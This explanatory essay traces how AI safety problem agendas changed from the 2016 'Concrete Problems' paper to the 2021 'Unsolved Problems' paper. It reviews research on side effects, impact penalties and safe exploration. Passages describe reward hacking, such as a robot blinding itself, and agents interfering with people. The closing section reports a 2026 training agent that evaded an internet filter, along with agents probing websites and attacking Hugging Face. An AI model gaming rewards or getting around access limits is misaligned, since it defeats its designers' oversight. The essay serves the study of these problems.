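# How academic AI safety problem agendas changed between 2016 and 2021

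## The 2016 and 2021 papers and how their problem lists correspond

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Most academic work in the field concerns machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data or trial and error rather than from rules written by a programmer, as in older software. Researchers sometimes publish problem agendas, which list open technical questions they hope others will take up, explain why each matters, and suggest experiments. These agendas are a fair record of what their authors thought the field was about at the time.

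*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning (ML) systems. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, September 2021) sorted twelve problems into four areas. The two papers share two authors.

Six people wrote the 2016 paper. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley. Schulman, still at OpenAI, and Steinhardt, by then at UC Berkeley, also wrote the 2021 paper, with Dan Hendrycks of UC Berkeley and Nicholas Carlini of Google. Companies employed four of the six authors in 2016 and two of the four in 2021, so "academic" is a slightly loose word for either paper, but both have the form of academic work and address machine learning researchers.

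### Basic terms

Readers of both papers need some vocabulary. A model is the program that training produces. In most of this work it is a neural network, a large array of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to raise a score, which is computed by a formula called the objective function. In supervised learning, the score measures how well the model's answers match labelled examples, such as photographs tagged with their contents. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system, usually called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after its actions. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more frequent. The rule that assigns the reward is called the reward function, and it serves as the objective.

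Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they choose a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. For example, designers who want a video site's users to enjoy themselves may count clicks or hours watched.

A model learns from examples called training data. Engineers hold back other examples, called test data, to check the result. The two sets often come from the same source, so a good test score is weak evidence of how the model will handle different kinds of inputs.

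A pretrained model is a neural network that engineers train once on broad data, such as much of the text on the web, and then adapt or prompt for many tasks. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is an example.

### The five problems of 2016

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended, harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of an AI system. Typically, a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and builds and deploys a system for it, which then produces harmful results that nobody expected. The cause may be a faulty objective, carelessness about the learning process, or another implementation error.

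Amodei and colleagues chose this framing partly to avoid the extreme scenarios that public discussion of AI accidents focused on at the time, above all superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. They thought accidents could be discussed productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them led to imprecise speculation. They wanted problems on which a machine learning researcher could run experiments immediately, and they ended the discussion of each of the five problems with a few experiments to start with.

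"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its problems into three groups by where in the design process things went wrong. The first group, side effects and reward hacking, covers cases where the designer wrote down the wrong objective, so harm would occur even with perfect learning and infinite data. The second, scalable oversight, covers cases where the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, such as asking a person about the case at hand, but cannot do so often. The system then has to extrapolate from a few samples and may do it badly. The third, safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift, covers cases where the objective is right and a system with perfect beliefs would behave well, but the actual system relies on too little data, poorly curated data, or a model too simple for the job.

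A fictional robot that cleans an office serves as the example throughout:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: with a reward for an environment free of messes, the robot switches off its own vision so that it finds none.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out a candy wrapper and put aside a stray phone, although it can only rarely ask people whether they have lost anything.
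- Safe exploration: the robot should try out mopping strategies, but never a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

The first two problems are easy to confuse. In the vase case, the objective covers the task but not the rest of the room, so it gives the robot no reason to avoid damage there. The robot that blinds itself exploits a loophole, satisfying the objective as written while defeating the designer's purpose. Both objectives are wrong, but a fix for one need not help with the other. For example, a penalty for disturbing the furniture would not stop a robot from turning off its camera.

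The grouping is imperfect. In its abstract, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes the last group as undesirable behaviour during the learning process. That fits the mop example but fits distributional shift poorly, because that problem typically starts after training, when the system meets a new setting. The fuller description in the body of the paper, bad decisions from insufficient data, covers both. The groups also overlap. A designer who cannot evaluate a system thoroughly has to train it on easier-to-measure signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, which make side effects and reward hacking more likely. Limited human oversight also makes safe exploration harder. A person could approve every risky action, but an agent may need to try too many actions, or try them too quickly, for anyone to keep up.

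The five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had received different amounts of earlier research. Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five, and they also had a large body of work to review on distributional shift. They found much less on side effects and reward hacking, and somewhat less on scalable oversight, and they describe their own suggestions for these problems as preliminary.

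### What the 2016 paper set aside

Near the end of the paper, Amodei and colleagues name six further topics that they regard as close to accidents or overlapping with them, but leave to others for reasons of scope. The topics are privacy (how to apply machine learning to sensitive data, such as medical records, and keep them private), fairness (how to make sure that systems do not discriminate), security (what a malicious adversary can do to a machine learning system), abuse (how to prevent people from using such systems to attack or harm others), transparency (how to understand what a complicated system is doing) and policy (how society should predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning). They call research on all six urgent and promising.

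A footnote distinguishes security from abuse. Security problems involve attacks on a legitimate machine learning system, as when a criminal tries to fool a face recognition system. Abuse involves attacks using a system the attacker controls, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" program to break into a website.

The 2016 list of accident problems already included some of the technical content of security. Attackers can alter an input slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and they are a standard topic in security. Amodei and colleagues discuss them under reward hacking. If a neural network computes the reward, an agent seeking high reward may find inputs that the network scores far too high, even without an attacker.

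### The four areas of 2021

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) defines its scope by a kind of event, accidents, while "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) defines its scope by a purpose. The 2021 paper counts as ML safety research any machine learning research that tries to increase the good that comes of adopting the technology. It gives special weight to long-term risks and to long-tail risks, which come from events that are individually rare but can do great damage. Its definition does not mention poor design, and it covers harm caused by attackers or badly run institutions if machine learning research can reduce that harm. To keep the scope manageable, the paper concentrates on cases where more capable systems are likely to be less safe, or where a problem is likely to become harder within the decade.

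The 2021 paper's first area is robustness, or withstanding hazards. It covers two problems: handling extreme events outside past experience (black swans and tail risks) and resisting deliberate attacks (adversarial robustness).

Monitoring is about identifying hazards, and it contains three problems. The first is anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs and unfamiliar forms of misuse to a human operator. The second is representative model outputs, which give people a true picture of what a model knows. This covers honesty and calibration (when a well-calibrated model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time). The third is hidden model functionality, which covers backdoors that an attacker plants during training and can trigger later, and capabilities that emerge in large models without their designers' knowledge.

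Alignment is the largest area, with five problems, and concerns hazards inherent in the model itself. Value learning means finding better approximations of things people care about but cannot easily measure, such as wellbeing. Translating values into action means getting a system to act on what it has learned about values; Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system that fails to do this to sociopaths, who may know what is moral and not do it. Proxy gaming occurs when a system exploits loopholes in a proxy. Value clarification would use machine learning to help people work out which objectives they ought to have, since values change and new ethical questions come up. Unintended consequences are outcomes that neither the person who set the proxy nor the system optimising it was aiming at.

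The fourth area uses machine learning to reduce risks from the setting in which people handle these systems. One of its problems is cybersecurity, because attackers can take over an otherwise sound model through the ordinary software around it. The other is informed decision making, which covers forecasting and advisory tools for leaders who have to direct powerful systems in a crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues first called this area external safety, then renamed it systemic safety in a later version of the paper, which they last revised in June 2022, without changing its two problems. In October 2021, a summary for general readers, *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), previewed only robustness, monitoring and alignment.

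The logic of the four areas appears most clearly in an appendix, where Hendrycks and colleagues treat risk roughly as a product:

risk = prevalence of the hazard × exposure to it × damage it does

The 2021 paper uses a wet floor as an example. A fan that dries the floor quickly makes the hazard less common, which the paper likens to systemic safety. A warning sign reduces exposure, as monitoring does. A young adult who slips is hurt less than an elderly person, and robustness likewise lowers vulnerability. Alignment, which aims to make the system itself less hazardous, has no counterpart in the example.

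Amodei and colleagues sorted problems by their cause in the design process, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues sorted them by the kind of protection a solution would give. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these protections to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where every layer has holes but several layers together stop more than any one of them. A single danger can therefore fall under several areas. For example, an anomaly detector, which belongs to monitoring, may catch a model gaming its proxy, which is an alignment problem. A problem from the 2016 list may therefore correspond to more than one area in the 2021 list.

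In its section on related agendas, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) credits "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) with making several research directions more concrete. It describes its own list as a revised and expanded collection of problems, made with five years of hindsight, and says that robustness and some parts of alignment extend themes from 2016. It presents some problems, such as emergent capabilities in massive pretrained models, as new because of recent progress in machine learning, and says it widens the scope to include hazards surrounding deployment. It does not go through the 2016 problems individually to say which it kept. Its appendix says that some problems once proposed in safety have since been discarded, but does not name them.

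### The trends behind each list

The two papers give different reasons why safety needs attention now. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues drew three trends from recent successes in computer vision, video games, self-driving cars and the board game Go. First, reinforcement learning, which ties an agent closely to its environment, was becoming more promising. Some of the five problems make sense only for systems of that kind, and others become more complicated there. Second, agents and environments were growing more complex. An agent can break more things in a fuller room, and it may need some sophistication before it can hack its reward dangerously. Amodei and colleagues suggest this may be why these problems had received so little study. Third, systems were gaining autonomy. A speech recogniser that only makes a recommendation to a person can do limited harm, while a machine that controls an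 industrial process can do damage before anyone can correct it. The paper calls these trends amplifiers and allows that the problems can exist without them.

Hendrycks and colleagues begin by noting that machine learning systems were growing rapidly, acquiring new capabilities, and entering high-stakes settings such as medicine, roads and military command centres. Their abstract mentions recent large-scale models as a source of new safety challenges. They also make arguments that have no close parallel in the 2016 paper. On timing, they cite a report for the US Department of Defense, according to which about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety fall early in its development. On competition, they argue that Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with its rivals, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people.

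The two papers differ in emphasis. The system imagined in the 2016 paper is typically a robot or game-playing agent that learns by acting and is designed for one task. In the 2021 paper, it is often a large model that many people use for many purposes, some of which its designers never considered. However, the 2016 paper also raises concerns about health systems and industrial plants, and the 2021 paper still describes future models as likely to behave more like agents.

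### Matching the lists

Hendrycks and colleagues do not compare the two lists item by item, so the problems have to be matched by the research each one involves, and some of the matches are debatable.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) uses the name proxy gaming for the problem that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) calls reward hacking. Both papers appeal to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The 2021 paper covers side effects under unintended consequences, where its suggestions include agents that prefer reversible actions and leave alone parts of the environment whose value is unclear. This category is broader than the 2016 one and includes platforms that maximised clicks and got their users addicted. The 2021 paper also lists feedback loops among side effects, whereas the 2016 paper puts them under reward hacking,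 with the example of an advertising system that shows popular ads in ever larger type.

The 2021 paper divides the 2016 problem of distributional shift between robustness and monitoring. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model to often perform well on unfamiliar data and to detect when it is performing badly. The 2021 paper covers the first goal under robustness to black swans and tail risks, and the second under monitoring, as part of anomaly detection and calibration.

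Scalable oversight and safe exploration no longer have their own headings in the 2021 paper. Two of its sections discuss ideas related to oversight. Under proxy gaming, Hendrycks and colleagues treat human approval as a proxy that a model could game by deception, and they propose systems that verify statements people could not check in a reasonable time. Under representative outputs, they ask for models that assert only what they believe. These ideas do not quite match the 2016 problem of how to train well with only a few true evaluations. Safe exploration has a weaker counterpart in the advice, under unintended consequences, that agents should respect constraints and act with caution, which is not specific to the learning period as the 2016 problem was.

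"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) set aside six related topics, and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) includes two of them, security and abuse, in its agenda. Security became adversarial robustness and backdoors. The "smart hacker" in a 2016 footnote closely resembles the 2021 concern that someone might fine-tune a state-of-the-art model for hacking and so lower the skill an attacker needs. Transparency did not become its own area, although the search for hidden functionality and the work on honest outputs address much of the same question. The 2021 paper still leaves privacy, fairness and policy out of its agenda, but lists them, along with ethics, as related areas it strongly supports.

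Several 2021 problems have no counterpart among the eleven items from 2016. These include emergent capabilities and value clarification. They also include the forecasting and advisory tools of systemic safety, unless these count as a technical answer to the 2016 heading of policy. Value learning is a borderline case, because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses learning a reward function from human behaviour but presents it as a technique that might help with the wrong-objective problems.

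| 2016 item | Status in 2016 | Place in 2021 | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Problem (wrong objective) | Alignment: unintended consequences | Close, but the new category is wider |
| Reward hacking | Problem (wrong objective) | Alignment: proxy gaming | Very close; new name |
| Scalable oversight | Problem (costly objective) | No heading; parts in proxy gaming and in representative outputs (honesty) | Loose |
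| Safe exploration | Problem (learning) | No heading; a trace in unintended consequences (constraints, caution) | Faint |
| Distributional shift | Problem (learning) | Robustness: black swans and tail risks; Monitoring: anomaly detection and calibration | Close, but in two areas |
| Security | Related topic | Robustness: adversarial robustness; Monitoring: backdoors | Close; now inside the agenda |
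| Abuse | Related topic | Monitoring: anomaly detection for misuse, hazardous capabilities; Systemic safety: cybersecurity | Close; now inside the agenda |
| Transparency | Related topic | No heading; parts in hidden functionality and representative outputs | Partial |
| Privacy | Related topic | Related area | Still outside |
| Fairness | Related topic | Related area; also one of the values that value learning should capture | Mostly outside |
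| Policy | Related topic | Related area; decision-making tools in systemic safety touch on it | Mostly outside |

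## Side effects and safe exploration after 2016

Negative side effects and safe exploration are the two problems from 2016 that most clearly assume an agent acting in a physical or simulated world, and neither kept its own heading in 2021. They are easy to confuse because both concern damage that an agent does while pursuing a goal. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, treat side effects as a problem of reward design and safe exploration as a problem of learning, since even a robot whose reward heavily penalizes breakage may break a few vases before it learns not to.

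### The impact penalty

A designer who worries about one vase can simply subtract points for breaking it. But a robot can also short out a socket or gouge a wall, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance. Amodei and colleagues therefore proposed a general penalty on changing the environment, which they called an impact regularizer. In its simplest form, the agent's score becomes:

score = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

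Here d measures how far apart two states of the world are, the baseline is the state that counts as undisturbed, and the weight λ sets how much disturbance matters relative to the task.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room and loses 1 point per move. The direct route takes 4 moves and breaks a vase, while a detour takes 6 moves and breaks nothing. Without a penalty for side effects, the direct route scores 6 and the detour 4, so training favours breaking the vase. Now suppose the robot also loses λd points, where d is the number of objects whose position or condition differs from the baseline and λ is 3. The direct route changes the box and the vase, so it scores 10 − 4 − 3 × 2 = 0. The detour changes only the box and scores 10 − 6 − 3 × 1 = 1, so training favours the detour.

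The weight λ matters a good deal even in this small example. If λ is below 2, the robot does best by breaking the vase. If λ is above 4, it does best by standing still, for a score of 0, because the penalty also counts moving the box, which is the robot's task.

The choice of baseline is harder. The obvious baseline, the state of the room at the start, fails as soon as anything else in the room can change. If a colleague in the room eats a sandwich, that adds one more difference from the starting state, so the careful detour now scores 10 − 6 − 3 × 2 = −2. If the robot spends one extra move blocking the colleague's way to the sandwich, it scores 10 − 7 − 3 × 1 = 0. A penalty meant to make the robot unobtrusive therefore gives it a reason to interfere with people. Amodei and colleagues recognized that such an agent would resist natural changes and the actions of other agents as well as its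 own effects.

The next candidate baseline was the state the room would have reached if the robot had done nothing. The colleague eats the sandwich in that case too, so the eaten sandwich no longer counts as a difference. The detour scores 1 again, and blocking the colleague lowers the score to −3.

This is better, but "doing nothing" may be hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops moving while it carries a heavy box is not being passive in any useful sense. Amodei and colleagues suggested that designers could instead start from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that they know to be safe but mediocre, and improve on it. The measure d also depends on how a programmer represents the room. A spinning fan can be represented as a constant object or as one that changes all the time.

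Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, added the more basic objection that doing nothing sometimes has a bad result, which it is the agent's job to change. A penalty for departing from that result may discourage the agent from doing the job, or encourage it to do the job, collect the reward and then restore the bad result. Krakovna and colleagues answer part of this objection by arguing that the baseline need not be safe or desirable, because its only role is to filter out changes that the agent did not cause. That is a reasonable account of what counts as a side effect, but it does not explain how to stop an agent from undoing its own work, and they too leave the choice of baseline to future research.

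### Empowerment and the button

A second proposal from 2016 was to penalise an agent's capacity to cause change, whether or not the agent uses it. One might not want a cleaning robot to carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. One candidate measure of this capacity, from information theory, is empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible future actions and its future state. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. An agent with two actions that reliably lead to two different states has one bit of empowerment, and one with eight actions that reliably lead to eight different states has three. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment and gains more if it finds a key.

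Researchers had mostly tried to maximise empowerment, because agents that seek it do useful things such as picking up keys. Amodei and colleagues considered minimising it, but explained that this would not quite work because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its surroundings, not how much it affects them. An agent that can only choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses has at most one bit of empowerment, although the impact could be enormous. Conversely, if a bystander writes down everything an agent does, the agent has maximal empowerment because the record depends on every action, even though the impact may be trivial. Penalising empowerment can also backfire, since an agent could reduce its options by smashing a vase now so that it can no longer break it later.

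Later work mostly took the opposite approach and tried to preserve options. Krakovna and colleagues point out that simply rewarding empowerment would not work, because an agent would then have a reason to stop other people from using things up. Penalising only a loss of empowerment relative to a baseline also fails, because empowerment measures how many states an agent can reach but not which ones. An agent could therefore break a vase, gain an unrelated option, and incur no penalty. The methods that followed track which outcomes an agent can still bring about.

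### Experiments from 2017 to 2020

Amodei and colleagues had suggested a first experiment in which an agent pursues a simple goal, such as moving a block, in a room full of vases. Researchers would rearrange the room in every episode and test whether the agent learned to avoid the vases without being told to. The experiments researchers first ran were simpler.

Leike and colleagues built nine environments called gridworlds, each a board of at most ten by ten cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. In every environment, the agent receives a reward, and a separate performance score that it never sees measures what the designers want. The reward and the hidden score differ in five environments, including the one for side effects and two for reward hacking. In the other four they are the same, and the task is difficult for other reasons.

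In the side-effects environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can later push it back. The hidden score deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to collect the reward and ignored whether the box could be moved back.

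This was expected, since neither algorithm has a way to infer a score it never receives. The experiment shows that the problem arises in a very simple setting and provides a baseline for later methods. It does not test any of the remedies proposed in 2016.

Several methods then tried to define side effects in terms of lost options. One was relative reachability, from an earlier paper by Krakovna and several of the same co-authors. For each possible state of the environment, it compares how quickly the agent can get there from its current state with how quickly it could have got there from the baseline. A state n steps away scores γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90, and an unreachable state scores 0. The method penalizes the agent only for reductions in these scores relative to the baseline, so an agent that breaks the vase is penalized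 for every state that contains an intact vase.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a method that derives a similar penalty from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. For example, a robot that has broken the vase cannot later put flowers in it. The method therefore rewards the agent for still being able to complete possible future tasks. Each future task is to reach one particular state, all states are equally likely to be the goal, and a goal n steps away again contributes γⁿ.

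On its own, this extra reward recreates the sandwich problem. If a person is about to eat some food, every future task that involves the food will soon become impossible, so the agent gains by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. To remove it, they imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real agent gets credit only once both have reached the goal. If the person would have eaten the food anyway, the imaginary agent can never reach a goal that requires it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. They prove that this removes the interference incentive in deterministic environments, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. In these environments, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

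The tests used gridworlds. In the sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, and taking the dish off the belt counts as interference. In the vase environment, a vase stands on the shortest path. The box environment is the one from 2017. In the coin environments, the agent collects two or three coins, and it can push the boxes in its way into places where they cannot be moved back. The table gives the average number of unwanted events per episode after training.

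| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks, do-nothing baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| The same, with a neural network estimating the values | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

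The second row shows why a simple preference for reversible actions is not enough. Once the agent has done one irreversible thing, it has lost its reward for reversibility and has no reason to avoid others. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and it would then lose no more reward for setting the kitchen on fire. In the coin environments, collecting a coin is irreversible because the coin vanishes, and the agent then pushes the boxes without regard to whether it can move them back.

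The results in the last two rows are less encouraging. The exact method ran out of memory on a small board with three boxes and three coins. The neural network version could handle that environment but still caused about one side effect per episode, a third as many as an ordinary agent caused.

### Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife

SafeLife, a set of environments by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, comes closer to the randomly arranged rooms in the 2016 proposal. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Patterns can be fragile, and a single disturbance may spread in ways that are hard to predict. SafeLife generates its levels at random, and a level can be in billions of states, compared with dozens in a typical gridworld. The agent earns points for tasks such as creating grey cells in marked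 places or removing red cells. Its reward ignores green cells, but the side-effect score measures how much their final arrangement differs from the one that would have arisen without the agent.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used SafeLife to test attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in an agent's ability to pursue goals other than its own. For a set of k auxiliary goals, the reward for taking action a in state s is:

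new reward = task reward − (λ ÷ k) × sum over the goals of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, do nothing)|

Q is the score the agent could eventually achieve on an auxiliary goal after taking the given action. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, which partly revives the 2016 idea of limiting influence.

Turner and colleagues chose an auxiliary goal without using any knowledge of what people care about. They let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into a single number, and used that number, which has no meaning to a person, as the only auxiliary goal. They then compared the penalised agent with an ordinary one that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, and with an agent that paid a penalty for differences from the starting state.

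The results varied by task. When the task was to create grey cells, the penalised agent in the easiest version had 27.8% of the ordinary agent's side-effect score and earned slightly more reward. With more green cells, it had 63% of the side effects and earned less reward. When the task was to remove red cells, it still caused about three quarters of the side effects. In the most dynamic task, in which special cells keep producing new living cells at random, it earned 111% of the ordinary agent's reward with 39% of the side effects.

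The simple starting-state penalty did well on side effects in the three static tasks, where little changes unless the agent changes it, although it reduced reward somewhat. In the dynamic task, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. This experiment demonstrated a problem with the starting-state baseline that had been raised as a thought experiment in 2016.

Turner and colleagues suggest that a single meaningless goal works because destroying patterns reduces an agent's ability to achieve many goals at once. This explanation is plausible but remains a hypothesis. The results with four or eight auxiliary goals surprised them, because more goals had meant fewer side effects in earlier gridworld experiments. The weight λ was again critical. When they raised it far enough, the agent stopped moving, as the box-carrying robot would with λ above 4.

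Researchers also disagree about when to start the comparison with doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Krakovna and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent opens its front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door is left open. The agent can be penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door, but it has to open the door anyway. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the agent has no reason to close it. Comparing with doing nothing since the start of the episode avoids this problem, because in that case the agent would never have opened the door.

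### Unintended consequences in the 2021 agenda

A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues listed this research under unintended consequences, in the alignment area. They cited attainable utility preservation and the future-tasks method as ways to avoid disrupting parts of an environment whose value is unclear, and SafeLife as an example of the more complex test environments they wanted. They also retained the idea of preserving options, preferring reversible actions because irreversible ones leave people with fewer choices and may destroy value that nobody has yet recognised.

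The section, however, omits the earlier formal work on baselines, distances and empowerment, and has only one paragraph of research directions. Its leading example of an unintended consequence is pollution and climate change, which no scientist or engineer intended. It also covers the danger that one value will crowd out others when a system pursues several, and the emergence of unintended intermediate goals such as self-preservation or power-seeking.

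The broader category describes large social systems more realistically, but much less exactly. In the vase example, an experimenter can say what the room would have looked like without the robot and count the differences, but nobody can rerun a society without its recommendation algorithms. The penalties described above need a simulated world, or at least a good estimate of what would have happened if the system had done nothing, which partly explains why they did not carry over to the broader category.

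### Exploring without accidents

All of these penalties shape what an agent does after it has learned. Turner and colleagues state that their agent can still make serious mistakes during training, which is the problem safe exploration addresses.

Reinforcement learning requires an agent to try actions with unknown results. Standard methods do this crudely, by choosing actions at random some of the time or by treating untried actions as promising. In a video game, the worst outcome is losing a life, but a robot helicopter can crash. According to Amodei and colleagues, more sophisticated exploration may be even more dangerous, since an agent that consistently pursues a bad plan can do more harm than one that acts randomly. Yet a little prior knowledge is often enough to identify a safer way to learn, such as reading a book about tigers rather than buying a tiger.

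Engineers usually hard-code a rule against the known disaster, for example by making a helicopter climb whenever it gets too low. This works when there are only a few known disasters, and it is unlikely to work for an agent that runs a power grid. Amodei and colleagues reviewed several more general approaches:

- **Risk-sensitive criteria.** An ordinary agent maximises its average reward. Suppose one action always pays 10, and another pays 12 in 99% of cases and −100 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 10.88, so an ordinary agent chooses it. An agent that maximises its worst outcome, or loses points for variance, chooses the first.
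- **Demonstrations and simulation.** An agent can start from examples of expert behaviour and stray only a little from them, or make its mistakes in a simulator and act more conservatively in the real world.
- **Bounded exploration.** Designers mark out a region in which even the worst action does limited or repairable harm, and let the agent do as it likes there. A drone far above the ground leaves time for a rescue.
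- **Trusted policy.** The agent may try anything that a reliable backup controller could recover from. It can dive as long as the controller could still pull out in time.
- **Human checks.** A person approves risky actions. The agent then has to judge which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

Each of these approaches depends on knowledge that the agent or its designers must already have. An agent cannot learn from its own experience to avoid a one-in-a-hundred disaster until that disaster has happened to it. Bounded exploration requires knowing which states are safe, and a trusted policy requires a model of the environment good enough to predict which actions the agent can recover from. Designers must therefore anticipate dangers that the agent would otherwise discover by trial and error.

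In the island gridworld of Leike and colleagues, a robot that is not waterproof has to walk to a goal, and at every step it receives its distance from the nearest water. An agent could use this information to stay dry from the beginning. A2C and Rainbow both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times, because neither algorithm uses the distance reading.

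In *Trial without Error* (2017), William Saunders, Girish Sastry and colleagues tested whether human oversight could prevent catastrophic actions during learning. A person watched an agent learn to play Atari games for about four hours and blocked every catastrophic action, and a second model was then trained to imitate the person's decisions and take over. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, this prevented all of them without hampering the agent's learning. When they were more complex, it reduced their number but did not eliminate them, because the agent found situations that the second model misjudged. Saunders and colleagues also estimated the human labour that harder environments would require and concluded that their implementation would not scale. This supports the worry from 2016 that an agent explores too much for people to supervise.

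In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, argued instead that safety requirements should be constraints, kept separate from the reward. In this approach, developed at OpenAI, an agent receives a reward for its task and, separately, a cost for unsafe events such as running into an obstacle. It has to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, so designers don't have to guess how much reward to subtract for a collision. Their test suite, Safety Gym, has 18 main environments, in which one of three simulated robots moves to a place, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards.

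Ordinary algorithms earned high rewards in Safety Gym but freely violated its constraints. Methods that adjust the penalty for violations during training, raising it while the agent is over the allowed limit, mostly kept to the limit but earned less reward. Constrained policy optimization, a more elaborate algorithm, kept to the limit less well than these simpler methods. Even the successful agents had accidents while they learned, so the suite measures how many accidents happen during training rather than requiring that there be none.

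### The missing heading in 2021

Safe exploration remains in the 2021 agenda only as advice on constraints, caution and reversible actions in the discussion of unintended consequences, where Hendrycks and colleagues cite *Trial without Error* and the Safety Gym paper together. In the robustness area, they discuss models that keep learning after deployment, but their concern is that someone will feed such a model poisoned data, not that the model will try something harmful in order to learn.

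An obvious explanation is that the main AI systems of 2021 did not learn by exploring. A language model like GPT-3 learns by predicting the next word of stored text, so a bad prediction during training increases the measured error but does no damage.

This probably explains part of the change, but it cannot explain all of it. Side effects also presuppose an agent that acts, yet they stayed on the list in a wider form. Hendrycks and colleagues expected future systems to be more agent-like and to take open-ended actions in complex environments, where exploration ought to matter most. Most reinforcement learning research had never involved dangerous exploration, because its agents trained in games and simulators. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues already described training in simulation as quite common, so the gap between the research problem and everyday practice predates large language models.

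Years before GPT-3, Leike and colleagues had also given a reason to lower the priority of such problems. They class safe exploration with the problems in which the reward is correct, and argue that agents have an incentive to overcome these themselves because doing so earns more reward. A faulty reward gives an agent no incentive to correct it, so they suggest addressing faulty rewards first. The argument is sound for an agent that fails to cope with a new environment, but it is weaker for exploration, because the incentive to stay out of the water takes effect only after the robot has fallen in. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say why they dropped the heading, so any explanation is an inference.

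### Agents that learn with live tools

The argument from pretraining is now much weaker. Developers now commonly follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as writing software or searching the web, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. These attempts are exploration in the old sense, and a bad one can have real effects if the model's tools are connected to real computers.

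OpenAI encountered this problem in September 2026. The company said that an agent in a training run on 20 September got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India report *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked that wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, so the reports differ on what prompted it.

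A query to a chatbot is a minor event, but it is relevant here because the filter was a form of bounded exploration, and it failed. A drone can change its height above the ground only by flying, but a software agent may find a gap in a barrier that its designers believed was closed. If the agent used the gap because outside help raised its score, rather than finding it by chance, this would also be a case of reward hacking. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents is a less direct example of the exploration problem because it took place during an evaluation.

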